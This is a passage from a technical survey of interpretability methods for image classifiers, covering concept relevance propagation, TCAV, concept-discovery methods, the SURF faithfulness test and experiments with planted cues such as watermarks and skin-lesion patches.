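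where the sums run over all positions in the unit's activation map, $z_i$ is the activation at a position and $R_i$ is its share.

The rankings differ because a unit's contribution depends on what happens in the layers above it. Suppose the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from two units, whose activations are 5 and 6 in image A and 2 and 1 in image B. Unit 1 responds more strongly to image A, but the next layer's output there is zero, so unit 1 contributes nothing through it. In image B the output is 1, and it would be zero without unit 1. Image A therefore ranks higher for unit 1 by activation, while image B ranks higher by RelMax.

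Choosing example images by a unit's contribution to the prediction instead of its activation can change what the unit appears to encode, as one channel in a late layer of VGG-16 shows. The images that activate it most contain brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but the classes for which it contributes most are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". For the top alligator image, it ranks second in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total absolute contribution. For the ambulance image that activates it most, it ranks 27th, with 0.8 per cent. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the network uses the channel mainly for grey colours and for coarse textures such as reptile scales, which artichokes resemble. Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the two methods selected mostly different images, with an average overlap below 0.3 even when both summed values over the whole activation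 map.

RelMax has its own bias towards images that the network classified with high confidence, because each share is proportional to the class score. It also uses LRP to choose the reference images as well as to attribute the prediction. If LRP assigns relevance to the wrong unit, RelMax will choose images on the same mistaken basis, and those images may seem to confirm the attribution. It is therefore sensible to look at both sets of images, as Achtibat and colleagues recommend.

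Even then, some units have no obvious name. When VGG-16 recognised a koala, four of its five most relevant channels in one layer focused on the animal's face, but Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what each of them contributed. Going through hundreds of channels is also slow. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2025, automates part of the work by passing each unit's reference images through a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space. A user can then search for units that match a word such as "watermark". As with MILAN, the result depends on how well the reference images represent the unit.

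### Checking the ranking by ablation

A unit's total measures its credit for the prediction, which isn't the same as the effect of removing the unit. In image B above, the basic LRP rule gives unit 1 twice the share of the unit above it, because 2/(2 − 1) = 2, and gives unit 2 a negative share equal in size to the upper unit's share. But setting unit 1 to zero removes the upper unit's share only once, because the ReLU keeps that unit's output from falling below zero. A ranking of units by their totals therefore needs a separate test.

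Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on 250 random ImageNet pictures that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50 per cent. For each picture, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by their totals, then ablated them one after another. Ablating the 14 channels with the highest totals reduced the network's confidence by 85 per cent on average, and ablating 20 reduced it by 95 per cent. When they started with the lowest totals, they could ablate about 500 channels before the confidence collapsed. This is good evidence that the ranking finds channels the prediction depends on. The ranking also makes the method more practical, because a user can examine 20 channels more easily than 512.

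However, those 20 channels don't fully account for the prediction. On average, 100 channels made up 95 per cent of the positive contributions. Removing a few important channels can ruin a prediction that also depends on many others.

In networks with shortcut connections, the choice of layer also matters. Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer of ResNet34 received more than half of the relevance on average, while another received less than 1 per cent. Ablating every channel in the second layer left the network's average confidence above 80 per cent. Someone who looked for a lettering unit only in that layer might wrongly conclude that the network ignored text.

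Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, comparing the ranking with a simpler one based only on activations. They had extended CRP to networks that draw boxes around objects or outline them pixel by pixel. For a box, they start LRP from that box's class score. For an outline of a horse, they start from the "horse" scores at all the pixels where "horse" scores highest. Ordinary saliency maps add little in these tasks because they often just reproduce the outline the network has already drawn.

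Ablating the channels with the highest LRP totals lowered the UNet network's scores on 100 outlined objects much more than ablating the most active channels did. A picture can contain several objects, and the most active channels may respond to the wrong one. In a photograph of a horse jumping, for example, some of them may respond to the rider. CRP also identified a unit that Dreyer and colleagues named "vertical bar". Its map showed that the network used the hurdle to outline the horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues had suspected that their horse classifiers used the same cue.

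### The watermark on the safe

The photograph of a safe with a watermark is one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples. They used a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and its ordinary LRP map already highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where the watermark was. Someone who noticed the faint letters could have suspected from the map alone that they influenced the prediction.

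To find out what the network recognised in the band, they computed a separate map for each channel in the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers, and added up each map's values inside the band. The six channels with the highest sums included number 361. (The paper calls channels filters. Its main text and its supplement list the top ones in different orders, but filter 361 is near the top of both lists.)

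These filters seemed to respond to thin white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most strongly. For filter 361, those images included spider webs and whiskers but no visible watermarks. Its RelMax images, however, mostly contained written characters. The usual method of naming a unit from its most activating images would therefore have missed this filter's connection to writing.

Achtibat and colleagues then started from the filter and searched for the classes to which it contributed most. These included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener" as well as "safe". The images had similar watermarks, often so faint that the paper marks them with arrows, and the filter's own maps highlighted the characters. A saliency map for one image of a safe could not have shown that the filter also contributed to the other classes. The search also complements the survey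 by Bykov and colleagues, who measured how added characters changed class scores but didn't identify the hidden units responsible.

None of this shows whether the network needed the watermark to recognise the safe. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the filters by their contributions inside the band, ablated the top 20 one by one, and recorded the probabilities of the four most likely classes. The filters helped, but the network still recognised the safe without them. In the test on 250 pictures, by contrast, ablating 20 channels usually destroyed the prediction, but those channels were the most important for the whole picture and were in a later layer of a slightly different network.

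Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also relies on legitimate features and works correctly on safes without watermarks. The first conclusion is plausible, but an experiment on one photograph can't establish the second. The door and dial may be unusually clear in this picture, and the network might need a watermark to recognize a safe seen from an odd angle. Other units may also respond to text, as some did in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment.

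### Predictions that depend on the cue

The same kind of ablation gave a very different result for a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 labelled "swimming trunks". The five most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to his upper body, skin and hair and to the water, but none seemed to respond to the trunks. When Achtibat and colleagues ablated the 20 channels that contributed most on the man's skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" dropped quickly.

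The saliency maps highlighted a suspicious region in both photographs, but only the swimming trunks prediction collapsed when the units that contributed to it were ablated. The comparison isn't exact, because the trunks units were in the last convolutional layer and the watermark filters were three layers earlier, where ablation tends to have a more gradual effect. It is also debatable whether bare skin is an unintended cue. People who wear swimming trunks usually show a lot of skin, so the cue is often useful, but it would fail on a catalogue photograph of trunks on a hanger.

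The skin lesion images in the ISIC collection provide a clearer case, because the coloured patches beside some lesions are medically irrelevant. Achtibat and colleagues call them band-aids. They trained VGG-16 on the collection and found a channel, number 248 in the last convolutional layer, that responded to the patches and was the most relevant channel in its layer for one such image. They then inserted the patch directly into the network's activations instead of the picture:

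$$Z(\alpha) = Z_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,M \odot (Z_{\text{with}} - Z_{\text{without}})$$

$Z_{\text{without}}$ contains a layer's activations for a picture without a patch, and $Z_{\text{with}}$ contains its activations for a picture with one. The mask $M$ is 1 at positions that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gradually replaces the activations at the covered positions.

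Across 160 pictures, inserting the patch raised the score for benign moles more than the score for any other class. In a second test, on 25 pictures that already had patches, replacing the activations at the patches with average activations for plain skin lowered the score for benign moles and changed some diagnoses. Both results are consistent with a network that uses a patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless.

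These tests show that the output depends on the patch, but they can't isolate the effect of channel 248 because they replace the activations of every channel at those positions. Channel 248 is still a good candidate because its LRP total rose when the patch was inserted and fell when it was removed. The next step would be to ablate that channel alone.

### Doubts about modified backpropagation

CRP inherits any faults in the LRP rule it uses. Achtibat and colleagues don't use the basic rule throughout the network, because it behaves much like gradient times input and becomes noisy in deep networks. They keep it, with a small constant added to the denominator, only for the fully connected layers. In the first convolutional layer, they divide each unit's share equally among all its inputs, which smooths the map. In the other convolutional layers, they count only positive contributions:

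$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \max(0, z_{i'j})}\,R_j$$

A unit that inhibits the unit above it receives no attribution from that higher unit under this rule. If a lower unit helped the network by suppressing a misleading pattern, its total attribution would not reflect that.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) makes a broader objection to methods that modify backpropagation. It argues that many of them don't explain a network's decision faithfully because scores from different starting points converge as they pass down through the layers. To see how this can happen when every fraction is positive, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its share to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other. A share of 1 that starts on the left becomes 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and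 0.496 after three. A share that starts on the right becomes 0.496 and 0.504 after three layers, so by then the starting point hardly affects the result.

For CRP, this problem threatens the pixel maps more than the totals in late layers. When a share reaches the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it has passed only through fully connected layers, where the rule still allows negative contributions. The successful ablation test used that layer. The watermark filters are three convolutional layers further down, so their totals are somewhat more exposed to the problem, and their shares must pass through many more layers to reach the pixels. The maps may still show the right location, since a convolutional unit can pass its share only to pixels in the part of the image it covers. But if the map for filter 361 traces the strokes of the letters precisely, that detail isn't strong evidence about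 what the filter detects.

*When Explanations Lie* also cites Kindermans and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that LRP can give incorrect explanations even for linear models if the input contains noise. A linear model has no deep layers in which scores could converge, so avoiding convergence would not be enough to make LRP reliable.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) acknowledges that modified backpropagation has helped detect spurious correlations, but argues that its results represent the input information the network used in its decision, not scores for how much each input mattered. If so, a statement such as "this channel accounts for 5.1 per cent" may be more precise than the method can justify, even when the map highlights the right thing.

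Researchers can rely less on LRP by using another method for the backward pass, since masking also works with ordinary gradients, or by using the totals only to choose which units to ablate. The conclusions about the safe and the swimming trunks depend on how the predictions changed after ablation. A mistake in the ranking could therefore have made the researchers miss an important unit, but it could not have produced the drop in confidence for "swimming trunks".

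### Units with several meanings

Filter 361 also contributes to predictions of "puma", where its maps highlight the whiskers, and "spider web", where they highlight the web itself. Permanently ablating it to fix the watermark problem could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes in which the filter responds to watermarks.

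The filter arguably has a single meaning, thin light lines, with letters, whiskers and webs as examples. Other units are harder to describe that way. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Achtibat and colleagues cite research finding that such units are rare in ImageNet networks, though they describe their own example with cars and coarse patterns as polysemantic.

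*PURE* (2024) tries to separate the meanings of such a unit. Its method, also called PURE, assumes that each meaning depends on a different set of units in the layers below, called a circuit. It takes the images that activate the unit most and calculates how much each lower unit contributed to the activation in each image. It then groups images with similar contributions using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a preset number of groups. PURE treats the original unit as several virtual units, one for each group. In the paper's main example, it splits a unit into one for "hairy dog" and one for "maze".

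Suppose a unit has two inputs from the layer below, one for fur and one for parallel lines. Their respective contributions might be 9 and 1 in one dog picture and 8 and 2 in another. In two pictures of mazes, they might be 1 and 9 in the first and 2 and 8 in the second. These contributions clearly separate the dogs from the mazes, even though the unit's activation is 10 in all four pictures.

Filter 361 would be a harder test for PURE. If letters and whiskers activate it through the same line detectors, the detectors' contributions will look alike for both, and PURE won't separate them. PURE also starts with the images that activate a unit most, and for this filter those contained no visible watermarks. It can't form a separate group for lettering if the images it sorts contain none. Starting from RelMax images might avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on LRP's totals.

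### Concepts spread over several units

The reverse problem occurs when one concept involves many units. At least six filters responded to the watermark on the safe, and each filter's total reflects only part of the network's use of it. CRP can keep several units at once, which adds their maps and totals together, but the user first has to decide which units belong together.

Grouping units by their activations can be misleading, because units with similar activations can contribute differently to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues compared the activation maps of all the channels in one layer of VGG-16 and found a group with similar maps that responded to buttons and small tiles. They then computed each channel's contribution to "remote control". Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class, and a channel for typical keyboard layouts counted against it. For "laptop computer",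 the signs were reversed. A fourth channel was active in the pictures of both devices but contributed little to either class, and mattered mainly for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels as redundant would have hidden the differences that the network used to tell these devices apart.

Looking for individual units may be even less useful in vision transformers, because Le and colleagues found no clear group of units for the coloured patches in ViT-B/16. A long list of units with small contributions would be hard to interpret, and ablating any one of them might have little effect.

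Selecting more units doesn't always isolate a concept. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 for both letters and whiskers, and unit B has an activation of 0 for letters and 1 for whiskers. Keeping only A mixes letters with whiskers, keeping only B misses the letters, and keeping both adds more whiskers. Subtracting B from A leaves 1 for letters and 0 for whiskers, but CRP's mask can't do this because it can only keep or discard whole units.

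## Attributing a prediction to concept directions

Subtracting unit B's activation from unit A's separates letters from whiskers, although neither unit does so alone. We can describe such combinations by treating a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Letters lie at (1, 0) and whiskers at (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) represents the subtraction because it multiplies the first activation by 1 and the second by −1, then adds the results. A single unit is the special case of a direction along one axis.

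The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks store concepts this way. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) cites the success of linear probes as the main evidence for it. A linear probe is a single layer trained to recognise a concept from a weighted sum of a network's hidden activations. A probe's success, like a unit's selectivity, doesn't show that the network uses the information.

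Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared directions with single units. They learned 512 directions without labels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, and named each one with Network Dissection. On average, 82 per cent of the image patches that a direction flagged carried its label, compared with 69 per cent for the layer's own units. Directions and units both missed about four fifths of the patches with the label. The gap in correctly flagged patches was much smaller on VGG16, at 61 against 58 per cent.

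### Testing a concept that the user chooses

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which measures whether a class score is sensitive to a concept. It works as follows:

1. Collect images of the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and save the activations of one layer.
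3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image $x$ of the class, such as zebras, compute how the class score $S$ changes when the activations $h(x)$ move slightly along $v$. This is the directional derivative $\nabla S(h(x)) \cdot v$.
5. Report the fraction of the class's images for which this derivative is positive. This is the TCAV score.
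6. Repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

The last step is necessary because any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots had a high TCAV score for "zebra", but the test eliminated that result.

In a constructed example, unit A responds to thin light lines of any kind, and unit B responds only to whiskers and webs. Two lettering images have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two random images have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The line $A - B = 1.5$ separates the two pairs with the widest margin, so $v$, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). The layers above compute the score for "safe" as $2\,\text{ReLU}(A - 2) + B$.

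| Photograph of a safe | Activations | Gradient | Derivative along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
| Second | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
| Third | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
| Fourth | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.71 |

*A constructed example. The TCAV score is 0.75, because three of the four derivatives are positive.*

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. If the factor in front of the ReLU were 1.1 instead of 2, the positive derivatives would fall to 0.07, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. The score also reflects only the effect of very small changes. Adding lettering as strong as in the concept images would raise unit A by 3 in the fourth photograph and raise its class score from 1 to 5. That photograph still lowers the TCAV score for lettering, because the ReLU is off at the starting point. If only a weighted sum separates a layer from the class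 score, the gradient is the same for every image, so each vector's TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

A TCAV score, unlike an LRP total, doesn't measure what contributed to a prediction, so it can be positive for safes that have no lettering. It is therefore more useful for questions about a whole class than for questions about a single photograph.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3. As expected, red was important for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they also found that arms mattered for "dumbbell". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". TCAV could also have revealed that "apron" was sensitive to Chinese characters if someone had supplied pictures of them, but the method could not identify which concepts to test.

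### What the concept images contain

A concept activation vector represents whatever separates the two sets of images, which may not be what the user meant. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The vector apparently encoded suits or ties along with the people who wore them. Similarly, photographs of shop signs might produce a vector for shop fronts instead of lettering.

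The concept vector also depends on the contrast images. Few random photographs contain whiskers or spider webs, so a classifier trained to separate lettering from random photographs could learn to detect only thin light lines. Kim and colleagues propose a variant, relative TCAV, that uses images of related concepts as the contrast. Contrasting lettering with whiskers and webs would make the vector represent the difference between them, but the user has to know which confusions to rule out.

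The probe dataset is the set of images used to produce a concept explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy (2023) analysed four representative methods and argued that research had concentrated on new methods and neglected the choice of probe dataset and concepts. The study found that changing the probe dataset can change the explanation of the same network, and that people can make practical use of at most about 32 concepts.

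Someone testing the score for "safe" could run into the first problem by choosing example images in the wrong script. The watermarks that affect "safe" are Chinese, so a vector trained on English signs might miss their effect, even though a user could call either set of images "lettering".

#### Tampering with the concept images

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone can change TCAV's result without touching the network or the images of the class. They changed each concept image $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, chosen to solve

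$$\min_{\delta_i}\; \lVert h(x_i + \delta_i) - \mu \rVert \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } 8/255$$

The target $\mu$ is the average activation of a different set of images. The altered pictures of stripes no longer produce a useful vector for stripes when that set is 1,000 unrelated images. If the set shows a second concept instead, the vector turns towards that concept. The changes are hard to see because they are limited to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

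After the attack, stripes no longer seemed to matter for "zebra", and scales seemed much less important for several classes of snake. Altering pictures of corgis to move them towards a honeycomb texture made corgis appear important for "honeycomb". The strength of the effect varied with the class, concept and layer. For "green snake", the altered images lowered the importance of scales only slightly in one layer but greatly in another. Changes computed on InceptionV1 also removed the apparent importance of stripes in MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, so an attacker doesn't need access to the network being examined.

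Attackers must control the concept images, so the attack is more dangerous when auditors download a shared collection than when they take their own photographs. TCAV's significance test offers little protection. It varies the random images between runs but keeps the same concept images, so corrupted concept images can produce a consistently wrong answer.

### Reading a concept and adding it

Another problem with TCAV is that the best direction for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for predicting what happens when the concept appears. Doumanoglou and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a patch's activations, which they take from Kindermans and colleagues:

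$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount of the concept, $s$ is the encoding direction (the direction in which the concept changes the activations), and $\beta d$ is everything unrelated to the concept. Measuring $\alpha$ requires a decoding direction $w$ that is orthogonal to $d$ ($w \cdot d = 0$) and satisfies $w \cdot s = 1$.

In the two-unit example, lettering adds only to unit A, so $s$ is (1, 0). Whiskers and webs add equally to both units, so $d$ is (1, 1). The decoding direction is then (1, −1), which matches TCAV's vector except in length. It measures lettering perfectly. Suppose some class has the score $A + 2B$. The derivative along TCAV's vector is −0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0, which suggests that lettering lowers the class score. But adding lettering to an image would raise unit A by 3 and the class score by 3.

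According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, Pahde and colleagues argued in 2024 that such tests should use the encoding direction. They estimate it by subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from those of images with it. In the example, this gives (5, 2) − (2, 2) = (3, 0), which is the correct direction. The estimate is correct only if the two sets have the same mix of whiskers and webs, so it still depends on the probe dataset.

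### Finding directions without a list

TCAV requires users to think of a concept before testing it. Several other methods look for directions in the activations first and name them afterwards. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) compare seven of these methods in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. The earliest approach grouped image patches with similar activations and treated each group as a concept. More recent methods allow a patch to contain several concepts.

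CRAFT, from Fel and colleagues, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts the activations in a table $H$, with a row for each image patch and a column for each unit, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$H \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a patch contains. For example, patches with activations (3, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 2) can be built from just two directions, (3, 0) and (2, 2), because the third patch is the sum of the first two. CRAFT repeats the factorisation in other layers to split concepts into smaller ones. It scores each concept's importance with Sobol sensitivity analysis, which varies the amounts of the concepts and measures the share of the variation in the class score that each one causes. This share has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept counts for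 or against the class. The factorisation also requires non-negative activations, which rules out most vision transformers.

Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), from Vielhaben and colleagues, represents a concept as a subspace with several directions. This makes sense for lettering, since dark letters on a light background may activate different units from light letters on a dark one. MCD splits an activation vector into a part for each concept and a remainder:

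$$h = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} p_{lj}\,v_{lj} + r$$

The vectors $v_{lj}$ span concept $l$, and $p_{lj}$ is the amount of $v_{lj}$ in the hidden activation. In the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum with weights $w_c$, concept $l$ contributes $\sum_j p_{lj}(w_c \cdot v_{lj})$. The contributions of all the concepts and the remainder, plus the bias, add up exactly to the class score. The remainder is the part of the activation that the concept vectors don't account for, and it has no interpretation.

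Its successor from 2025, HU-MCD, first divides the images with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects, then looks for concepts among the segments. Kumar and Ahuja say this is meant to make the concepts easier for people to understand. The importance scores work the same way as in the earlier method. Segmentation may not help with the watermarked safe, because the outline of the door also contains the letters.

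Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first applied widely to language models, have recently also become popular for vision models. In the version that Kumar and Ahuja tested, an encoder turns the activations into a long list of concept strengths and sets all but the largest few to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

$$a = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\,a$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Each column of $W_d$ is a concept direction, and all classes share these directions. Training doesn't produce importance scores, but in the last layer they can be calculated from the class weights, because a concept with strength $a_j$ and direction $d_j$ adds $a_j(w_c \cdot d_j)$ to the score for class $c$. In earlier layers, researchers can switch a concept off and observe how the output changes. Lim and colleagues did this with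 PatchSAE by masking concepts and measuring the change in accuracy.

A method that only minimizes the error in reconstructing the activations can leave out something the decision depends on. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 0.5, and their weights for the class are 0 and 8. The second unit supplies the entire class score of 4, but omitting it adds only 0.25 to the squared error, while omitting the first adds 100. A unit that detects a faint watermark could easily have a similarly small activation and large weight.

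### The watermark that said "rook"

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn a set of detectors without reconstruction. Each detector has a decoding direction $w$ and a threshold, and the set is trained so that every image patch activates only a few detectors. They estimate each encoding direction from the patches that activate its detector. They also use the network's weights as a guide. They shift the activations to a point where every detector is at its threshold, and favour directions that make the network's prediction there as uncertain as possible, because without clear evidence for any concept, the prediction should not favour any class.

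This guidance, together with a term that links the two kinds of direction, raised the number of directions with a significant effect on at least one class from 93 to 673 out of 1,120 on EfficientNet. On ResNet18, the number rose only from 291 to 304 out of 448.

They tested whether the method could find and remove a planted cue. They trained a small network with five convolutional layers to recognise chess pieces as bishops, knights or rooks, and wrote the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook images. The network then classified every watermarked test image as a rook, whatever the piece was. About a third of those images showed rooks, so its accuracy on them was 0.34.

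With six directions in the last convolutional layer, one detector responded to the watermark. The area it marked had an intersection over union of 0.85 with the watermark's true area. Its encoding direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction calculated from knowledge of which images had the watermark. Moving activations along the encoding direction consistently raised the probability of "rook" and lowered the probabilities of the other two classes.

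To correct the network without retraining it, Doumanoglou and colleagues subtracted the watermark wherever the detector found it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(x - m\,k\,s)$$

Here $s$ is the encoding direction, $m$ is the detector's output (between 0 and 1), and $k$ reduces the amount of the concept to the average for patches without a watermark.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
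| Without watermark | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| With watermark | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Both sets together | 0.64 | 0.78 |

*The chess experiment by Doumanoglou and colleagues.*

Subtracting along a random direction gave no improvement in nine of ten trials and an improvement of 15 percentage points in the tenth. Subtracting along the decoding direction didn't help either. The improvement from subtracting along the encoding direction is therefore good evidence that this direction carried the watermark's influence, and that the difference between reading a concept and adding it matters in a real network.

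The correction was incomplete, as the network still labelled 30 per cent of the watermarked bishops "rook". On clean images, the share of rooks it recognised fell from 0.92 to 0.82 while the share of knights rose from 0.95 to 1, so the overall accuracy doesn't show the decline for rooks. The correction may have removed some real evidence for rooks.

It was also an easy case. The watermark always had the same text and appeared in the same corner, away from the piece, where a saliency map might have exposed it too. The last convolutional layer had only 2 by 2 positions, so one position roughly corresponded to that corner. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that six directions were enough to find the watermark, but someone who didn't know about the watermark couldn't have chosen the number this way. A faint watermark across the door of a safe, in a network with 1,000 classes, would be a much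 harder test.

### Rebuilding the class scores from concepts

If a list of concepts with importance scores really explains an output, a person should be able to calculate the output from it. Kumar and Ahuja turn this idea into a test called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. It multiplies the amount $p_{ck}$ of each concept by its importance $\alpha_{ck}$ for class $c$, adds up the products, and compares the resulting scores with the network's:

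$$\hat{S}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{ck}\,p_{ck}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - \hat{q}_c|$$

The $q_c$ are the network's probabilities and the $\hat{q}_c$ are those calculated from the explanation. The error $E$ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. SURF also reports the average error in the class scores.

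They checked the test by randomising explanations, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised networks. The last layer's own weights are a perfect explanation of that layer, and SURF gave them an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importance scores and to 0.883 when the directions were random too. An older measure, which rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the original last layer, still gave a perfect result with random importance scores because it never uses those scores. Another measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, did far better with a completely random explanation than with the perfect one. In one version, it matched the model's label for 98 per cent of images with the random explanation and 9 per cent with the perfect one.

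The main comparison used a ResNet-50 trained on the 101 classes of Caltech-101, with five concepts per class. The table includes three methods not described above. ICE also factorises activations but scores importance with TCAV. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that preserve the network's accuracy and divides the credit among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition and gradients.

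| Method | Error in probabilities | Average error in class scores | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

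*Results from Kumar and Ahuja. The rank correlation compares the order of the classes according to the explanation and the network.*

Five of the seven methods reproduced the network's top class for at least nine images in ten, but all of them got the other classes badly wrong. The sparse autoencoder was the most faithful here, but on a VGG11 its error in the probabilities was 0.567, and it matched the top class for only 62.4 per cent of images. On a vision transformer that estimated people's ages, the autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average. Using more concepts didn't reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, but CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or became worse on at least one measure.

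The test puts some of these methods at a disadvantage. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variation and weren't designed to add up to a class score, so a large numerical error is unsurprising. But CRAFT's rank correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, was still only 0.068. Kumar and Ahuja identify another cause, which is that most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, while SURF also applies them to images of all the other classes. Someone who wants to know only why a safe was labelled "safe" may not need the explanation to predict the score for "broom", but the errors matter a great deal to someone asking why the network chose "safe" over "carton".

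A low error doesn't make an explanation informative either. The perfect explanation in the check is a single direction for "safe", the weights for that class. It reproduces every score without showing whether the network uses the door or the lettering. SURF also applies only to the last layer, so it couldn't test an explanation based on the watermark filters in VGG-16, which are several layers earlier.

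Earlier researchers usually tested concept methods by deleting concepts and checking how the network's output changed. Kumar and Ahuja reject this approach because it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and because the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally processes. Both objections also apply to ablating units. They are good reasons to compare any deletion with a control, such as the random directions in the chess experiment, but a large and specific effect like the one on "rook" is still informative.

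### Cues that nobody listed

TCAV did well in an experiment with planted captions, but the researchers knew which concept to test. Discovery methods don't need a list of concepts, but they can't find a watermark if none of the photographs used to learn the directions has one. Using the network's own training images, as Doumanoglou and colleagues did, guards against this, since any cue the network learned during training must occur in them.

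A person also has to recognise what each direction represents. The sparse autoencoder for Caltech-101 had 505 directions, far more than the 32 concepts that people can reportedly use, although only five are active at a time, which keeps an individual explanation manageable. Doumanoglou and colleagues also found that on most networks their more interpretable directions influenced the predictions somewhat less than directions from simpler methods, so the directions that are easiest to name may not be the most influential.

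Even if a method found a direction for the watermark on the safe, that direction would be hard to interpret. The highest-scoring images might all show safes with letters across the door, so a person could reasonably name the direction "safe door". Adding letters to photographs of other things would test that name, because a direction for lettering should respond to the letters and a direction for doors should not.

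## Experiments on whether explanations reveal a planted cue

To test whether explanations reveal a planted cue, researchers train one model on images in which the cue predicts the class and another on images in which it doesn't. They then show explanations from both models to a person or score them with a metric. If the explanations are informative, the person's judgment or the scores should identify which model uses the cue.

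The second model matters as much as the first, because a method that highlighted the cue wherever it appeared would flag every model that used the cue but also wrongly flag every model that ignored it.

### Making a model depend on the cue

A model may ignore a planted cue if the rest of the picture is informative enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier benchmark in which the background always matched the label, "dog" or "bird". A model trained on these pictures did well when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both. This undermines the benchmark designers' assumption that a correct saliency map would highlight only the background.

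Zhou and colleagues force a model to use the cue by making everything else less informative. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and swap it otherwise, then add the cue according to the resulting label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, the labels are random with respect to the original image, so a model that gets 95 per cent of them right must be using the cue for nearly all of its success.

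Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, leave the labels alone and measure the dependence afterwards. They take images that the model does not assign to class $j$, add the cue for that class, and calculate

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{does not predict } j \text{ without it})$$

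A model counts as relying on the cue if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study. This test provides the same kind of evidence as pasting a source tag onto an image of a Ferrari.

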